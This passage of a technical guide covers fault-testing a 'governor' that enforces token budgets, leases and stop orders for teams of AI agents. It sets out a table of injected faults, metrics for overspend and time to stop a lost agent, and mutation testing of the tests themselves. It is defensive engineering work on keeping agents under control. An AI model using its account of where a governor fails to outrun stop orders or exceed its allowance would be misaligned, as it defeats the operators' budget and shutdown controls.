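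### Spreading out the restart

Random delays prevent a surge of requests when the governor restarts, but they hold up the agents. A delay of up to a minute averages 30 seconds, less than 1% of the example team's hour. But an allowance may expire while its agent waits, and an agent near its deadline may no longer have time to finish.

Leases can bring the surge back. If 500 agents all receive a 60-second lease just after a restart, they will all request renewals about a minute later. The governor can prevent this by varying the lease lengths between, say, 45 and 75 seconds. It should also handle stop orders separately, so they don't wait behind 500 renewals.

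### Testing the governor by breaking it

Evidence for these methods comes mostly from ordinary distributed systems. Databases and file servers have used replication, escrow and leases for decades, but the agent papers from 2026 offer mainly designs, proofs and small prototypes. No published test appears to measure how much each method helps when a team of model-driven agents loses its governor mid-run. An operator therefore has to test the governor with the team that will use it, on copies of the file store and ticket system.

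Each test should break the governor in one way:

| Fault | How to cause it | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | Kill the governor at different points in a call | The ledger still covers every call that may have run |
| Delay | Hold back every reply for ten seconds | A repeated request reserves the budget only once |
| Lost connection | Cut off the coder's gateway from the governor but not from the provider | The coder stays within its allowance and starts no call after its lease expires |
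| Outdated records | Give the governor a copy of the ledger that is 30 seconds old | The governor detects the copy's age and approves nothing against it |
| Overload | Send twice as many calls as the governor can handle | The queue stays short, and stop orders still get through |

In a crash test, the timing of the crash matters most. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation* killed its programs just before and just after each important write. After each kill, the operator should check that the restarted governor has freed tokens only for calls that certainly never went out. A test that kills the governor only when it is idle will miss the mistakes that can occur around these writes.

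To deal with overload, the operator first has to measure the governor's capacity, which can be low. In *Governed MCP*, each check takes about 360 milliseconds and a lock allows only one check at a time, so the system can handle at most about 2.8 tool calls a second. Fifteen agents that each make one call every five seconds would exceed that.

The operator should measure four things in every test:

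- **Overspend** is the provider's total minus the limit. The operator shouldn't take the total from the ledger, because the ledger may be what has failed.
- **Time to stop** runs from the fault to the last call that any service accepted from an agent that should have stopped. As in the stop drill, it comes from the services' own logs.
- **Wrongly blocked actions** are calls that the governor refused but would have approved with correct records and enough capacity. The operator can find them by checking each refused call again after the test.
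- **Recovery time** ends when replies are as fast as before the fault and agents are completing work again. A governor that has restarted but has a queue of 500 calls hasn't recovered.

Improving one of these measures can worsen another. A governor that blocks everything after a fault stops quickly and has no overspend, but it wrongly blocks a lot of work. One that gives agents large allowances blocks little but may take minutes to stop a lost agent. The operator should therefore set a limit for each measure before testing. For the example team, the limits might be no overspend, 60 seconds until the last new call, five wrongly blocked actions and five minutes to recover.

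The tests can also be faulty. To check them, the operator can add a known mistake to a copy of the governor, such as returning an allowance as soon as its lease expires, and rerun the tests. If the tests still show no overspend, they aren't creating the situation in which the mistake causes one. In this case, the test would have to cut the coder's connection during a call and then give the coder's tokens to the reviewer before the call ends.
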